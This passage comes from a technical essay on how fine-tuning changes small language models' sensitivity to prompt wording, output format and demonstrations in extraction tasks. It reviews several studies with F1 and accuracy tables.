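Fine-tuning appears to increase sensitivity in the first row but not in the second. Formatting errors cannot explain this, because the model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time. Average accuracy was also nearly the same under both methods, at about 67% after training. Choi gives no confidence intervals for the differences in sensitivity, and they are small, so the safest reading is that there was no clear change. The first row is closer to extraction, where the model has to write its answer. The results also add to the dispute over how much of prompt sensitivity comes from scoring, since two reasonable scoring methods lead to different conclusions about whether training helped.

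The product-search test gives more direct evidence that a model does better on the prompt it was trained on, because both training prompts were among the ten test prompts. When the model wrote its answers, accuracy on prompt 1 was 70.3% after training on prompt 1 and 68.8% after training on prompt 10. Accuracy on prompt 10 was 69.6% after training on prompt 10 and 68.3% after training on prompt 1. Training on the exact wording of the test prompt therefore added 1.3 to 1.5 points compared with training on the other prompt. The two versions were nearly equal on the other eight prompts, at 66.7% and 66.5%. When Choi compared label probabilities instead, the gain from training on the same wording was about one point.

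### Merchant names under two prompts

The evidence for extraction itself is less direct. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) had models extract ten fields from Mastercard payment records such as "SQ* WAL-MART #1234". The fields included the merchant's name, a payment intermediary and an address, and the models had to leave absent fields empty. The training set had 6,125 records, and the results cover 1,213 of the 1,222 test records.

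The researchers wrote two prompts with the same rules for the fields. The longer one also included the JSON schema and an instruction to analyse the transaction internally first. The shorter one contained a direct request for the record and named the fields only in the rules. The table gives the F1 for each prompt, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Model | Before: longer | Before: shorter | Gap | After: longer | After: shorter | Gap |
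|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 2.5 | 27.1 | 24.6 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.7 | 9.6 | 16.1 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48.7 | 55.1 | 6.4 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 0.5 |
| Aya 3.35B | 38.4 | 36.6 | 1.8 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.1 | 62.1 | 3.1 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 65.4 | 75.8 | 10.4 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 0.5 |
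| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0 | 69.8 | 11.8 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 0.2 |

The average gap between the prompts shrank from 9.3 points to 0.7. Part of the original gap came from output that could not be parsed. Before training, Qwen 3.5 4B returned parseable JSON for 74% of records with the longer prompt and 100% with the shorter one. After training, every model returned parseable JSON for at least 95.8% of records under both prompts.

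However, the gap before training compares one model under two prompts, while the gap afterwards compares two models per row, each tested only on the prompt it was trained on. The small gap after training shows that the choice between these prompts hardly mattered as long as training and testing used the same one. It does not show how a model trained on the longer prompt would do with the shorter one.

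Much of the narrowing also reflects the models making fewer errors. The average gap was about 15% of the distance to a perfect score before training and about 11% afterwards. Huang and colleagues reported the best of 12 saved versions of each model, chosen by its score on the test records, so the F1 scores after training are somewhat too high.

### Adding a label list or removing demonstrations

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, the relation-extraction study that drew one of ten instruction templates for each test item, used the same ten templates in training. It fine-tuned five models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on pooled datasets. The researchers did not compare scores between templates, so the results cannot show whether training on ten wordings made the models insensitive to wording. They also changed two other parts of the prompt, and both changes affected the results.

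The first was a list of the allowed relation labels. Average F1 was 0.766 with the list and 0.798 without it, and scores were higher without it on eight of the nine datasets. On GIDS, which has only four relations besides "no relation", the list lowered F1 from 0.833 to 0.704. The share of outputs with an allowed label was only slightly higher with the list, at 88.2% compared with 87.5% without it.

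The researchers conclude that the models had already learned the schema in training. The list may also have made the prompt unfamiliar, since the training prompts apparently contained no list. Training cut off inputs after 1,024 tokens, and many prompts for REBEL, a dataset with 268 relations, would have exceeded that limit with the labels included, but none were cut off. An untuned model might well benefit from the same list, so advice for writing prompts may no longer apply after fine-tuning.

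The researchers also trained some versions with two demonstrations in each prompt and others with none, then tested the versions trained with demonstrations both with and without them. The table shows average F1.

| Model size | Trained and tested without | Trained with, tested without | Trained and tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion weights | 0.647 | 0.373 | 0.778 |
| 3 billion weights | 0.817 | 0.679 | 0.823 |

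Models trained with demonstrations did far worse when tested without them. The small ones lost more than half of their F1 and fell well below models that had never seen a demonstration. At 3 billion parameters, models trained and tested with demonstrations scored barely higher than models trained and tested without them, but removing the demonstrations after training lowered F1 by 14 points. A team that trains on few-shot prompts and later drops the demonstrations to save tokens could therefore lose more than it gained from them.

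These averages leave out two versions that failed even though they had trained on all ten templates and were tested, as in training, on prompts without demonstrations. One, based on Qwen2.5 3B, often answered with labels from the wrong dataset and reached an F1 of 0.28. The other, based on SmolLM3 3B, wrote the marker that opens a passage of reasoning instead of a label and scored zero. Varying the wording of the question did not protect the models against changes or faults elsewhere in the input. Each version comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

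### The output format as part of the training data

A developer who fine-tunes a model also chooses the output format it learns. *Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, 2026) tests this choice in over 280 experiments, using eight models of 3 to 32 billion weights, six datasets and six output formats. The formats carry the same information, and a program with access to the input text can convert any one into any other. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination and gave it only the raw text, with no instruction, so the prompt could not affect the comparison.

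The results for Llama 3.1 8B vary widely on BC5CDR, a set of biomedical abstracts in which the model has to find chemicals and diseases. They vary much less on PHEE, where it has to find the word that signals a drug's harmful or beneficial effect. In the second column, PER stands for a person and GPE for a place.

| Format | Output for "Alice visited Paris" | BC5CDR precision | BC5CDR recall | BC5CDR F1 | PHEE F1 |
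|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuples | ((Alice; PER) (Paris; GPE)) | 31.6 | 78.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 |
| JSON | a list of objects, each with a type and a name | 57.3 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| XML | the sentence, with tags around each name | 88.3 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 68.8 |
| Inline labels | the sentence, with a label attached to every word | 90.1 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 69.5 |
| Columns | one word and its label per line | 89.2 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 66.4 |

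The sixth format expresses each entity as a phrase in ordinary English. For all eight models, its F1 and precision on BC5CDR are exactly halfway between those for JSON and tuples, so these scores may not be separate measurements.

BC5CDR's abstracts average 188 words and 19 entities, and many mention the same entity several times. With tuples or JSON, the models often repeated the same entity until they reached the length limit. Precision and recall imply that, for every 100 entities in the reference, Llama returned about 169 wrong entries with tuples and about 10 with inline labels. It missed about 22 entities with tuples and 11 with inline labels, so most of its drop in performance with tuples came from surplus entries. Ravikumar and colleagues write in their introduction that a change of format makes a model miss over 40% of the entities, but the lowest recall they report on BC5CDR is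 63%, which means 37% were missed.

This kind of loop is hard to sustain with inline labels, because the model has to reproduce the abstract word by word, so the text determines what comes next. The model also has to decide about every word, including those that belong to no entity, so it is less likely to skip one. In a list, it can stop early or repeat itself at any point. The repeated names occur in the abstract, so checking whether each name appears there would not catch them. A program could remove many of the repeats by limiting each name to the number of times it occurs in the text.

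These advantages disappear on PHEE. Its texts average 22 words and one event, usually expressed by one word, so the list of tuples is short and the model is unlikely to loop. Labelling every word gives the model about twenty chances to mark the wrong one. Qwen models in particular often labelled a word that came before the correct one. With inline labels, the model must label or skip each word in order, so it can label an early candidate before it reaches a better one. Qwen2.5 3B scored 68.4 with tuples and 61.8 with inline labels. For Llama, the difference was less than a point.

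The F1 difference between JSON and tuples was 21 points for Llama on BC5CDR, although Ravikumar and colleagues describe the two formats as practically interchangeable because they differ by 2.3 points on average. Larger models tended to vary less between formats, but even Qwen2.5 32B scored 80.5 with tuples and 89.0 with inline labels on the same data.

Fields with long, repetitive lists, such as all the drugs in a patient's history, are probably most at risk. But inline labels can't fully replace JSON because, like the older taggers, they can only mark words in the text, so they can't supply a converted date or an inferred category. They also make the output about as long as the document, which increases the cost of every extraction.

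### Training on varied prompts

If a single prompt leaves the model's behaviour under other wordings open, the obvious remedy is to vary the prompt during training. The loss then becomes an average over a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$ as well as over documents:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,\,Y^*)}\left[\log p_\theta(Y^* \mid X, P)\right]$$

A model that recognises only one wording now does badly on most of the training data.

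Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, tested this approach on Llama 3 8B. They had ten language models write prompts for each task, some with human-written examples and some without, and set aside about one in nine of the prompts for testing. Training used one randomly drawn prompt at a time, changing it after a fixed number of steps. The tasks were multiple-choice reasoning and reading comprehension, not extraction. The table shows accuracy across the test prompts, averaged over five tests.

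| Training | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| The prompt most accurate on the training data | 80.3% | 3.6 points |
| One prompt from an automatic search (ZOPO) | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| Varied prompts (PAFT) | 87.6% | 1.6 points |

Fine-tuning on varied prompts cut the standard deviation to a third of what it was with one human-written prompt, and also raised average accuracy. Training on a fixed prompt still nearly halved the untuned model's standard deviation in Wei and colleagues' own results, although they argue that it undermines robustness. This reduction agrees with Choi's results for the smaller Qwen3 models.

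The test prompts came from the same ten language models as the training prompts, so a prompt that a person wrote in a hurry might differ more from the training prompts. The base model is also from 2024, and Choi's results suggest that a newer model that is already stable before fine-tuning may gain much less from it.

Choi describes a related method, contrastive instruction tuning. It constructs differently worded instructions with the same meaning and uses contrastive learning to help the model handle wordings it has not seen. This changes the training objective as well as the data, so it takes more work to implement than swapping prompts.

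Training on varied prompts adds little computation. PAFT still pairs each document with one prompt at a time, so a pass through the data takes the same number of training steps. The extra work is in writing the prompts and, for extraction, checking them. If one paraphrase omits the rule that the court's percentage takes precedence over the expert's, the training set pairs two different instructions with the same answer, and the model learns that the rule makes no difference.

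If the insurer later decides that it wants the expert's percentage and changes the rule in the prompt, a model that has learned to ignore differences between prompts may keep extracting the court's figure. To avoid this, the training set could include some prompts with the opposite rule and records that follow it. None of these studies tested whether models trained on varied prompts still respond when an instruction changes in meaning.

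### When the deployed prompt is the training prompt

Robustness to paraphrase has little value when the schema is stable and users cannot edit the prompt. An extraction system usually sends the same prompt with every document, and if that is the training prompt, the model never receives another wording. The payment records support this, since the two prompts gave nearly equal results when the training and test prompts matched.

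But prompts change often. A new field needs a new definition, and someone may add a label list that seems harmless, though adding one lowered the relation-extraction models' scores by 3.2 points on average. Prompts that include retrieved demonstrations differ for almost every document. Once a model is fine-tuned, each such change needs a new test and perhaps a new training run, whereas a team that only prompts its model can revise the wording and test it the same day.

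A system can also behave differently even when the prompt is unchanged. Huang and colleagues moved 14 of their fine-tuned models from a workstation to a commercial hosting service and tested them on the same records. The Gemma and Qwen models lost at most 1.1 points of F1, and two of them gained slightly. The two versions of Aya lost 2.7 and 5.1 points. The researchers did not find the cause, but they suggest several possibilities, including software versions and request handling. Such a loss could occur if the service formats the conversation differently from the training data, because the model would then receive different tokens.

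Matching the training and test prompts also does not fix a poor choice made before training. The Llama model that scored 45.0 with tuples had been trained on that format and received the same kind of input in training and testing. A developer can discover such a problem only by training with another format and comparing the results. Trying another output format takes minutes with a prompted model, but a fine-tuned model needs another training run. The 288 combinations in that study used about 1,400 hours of GPU time, or roughly five hours each.
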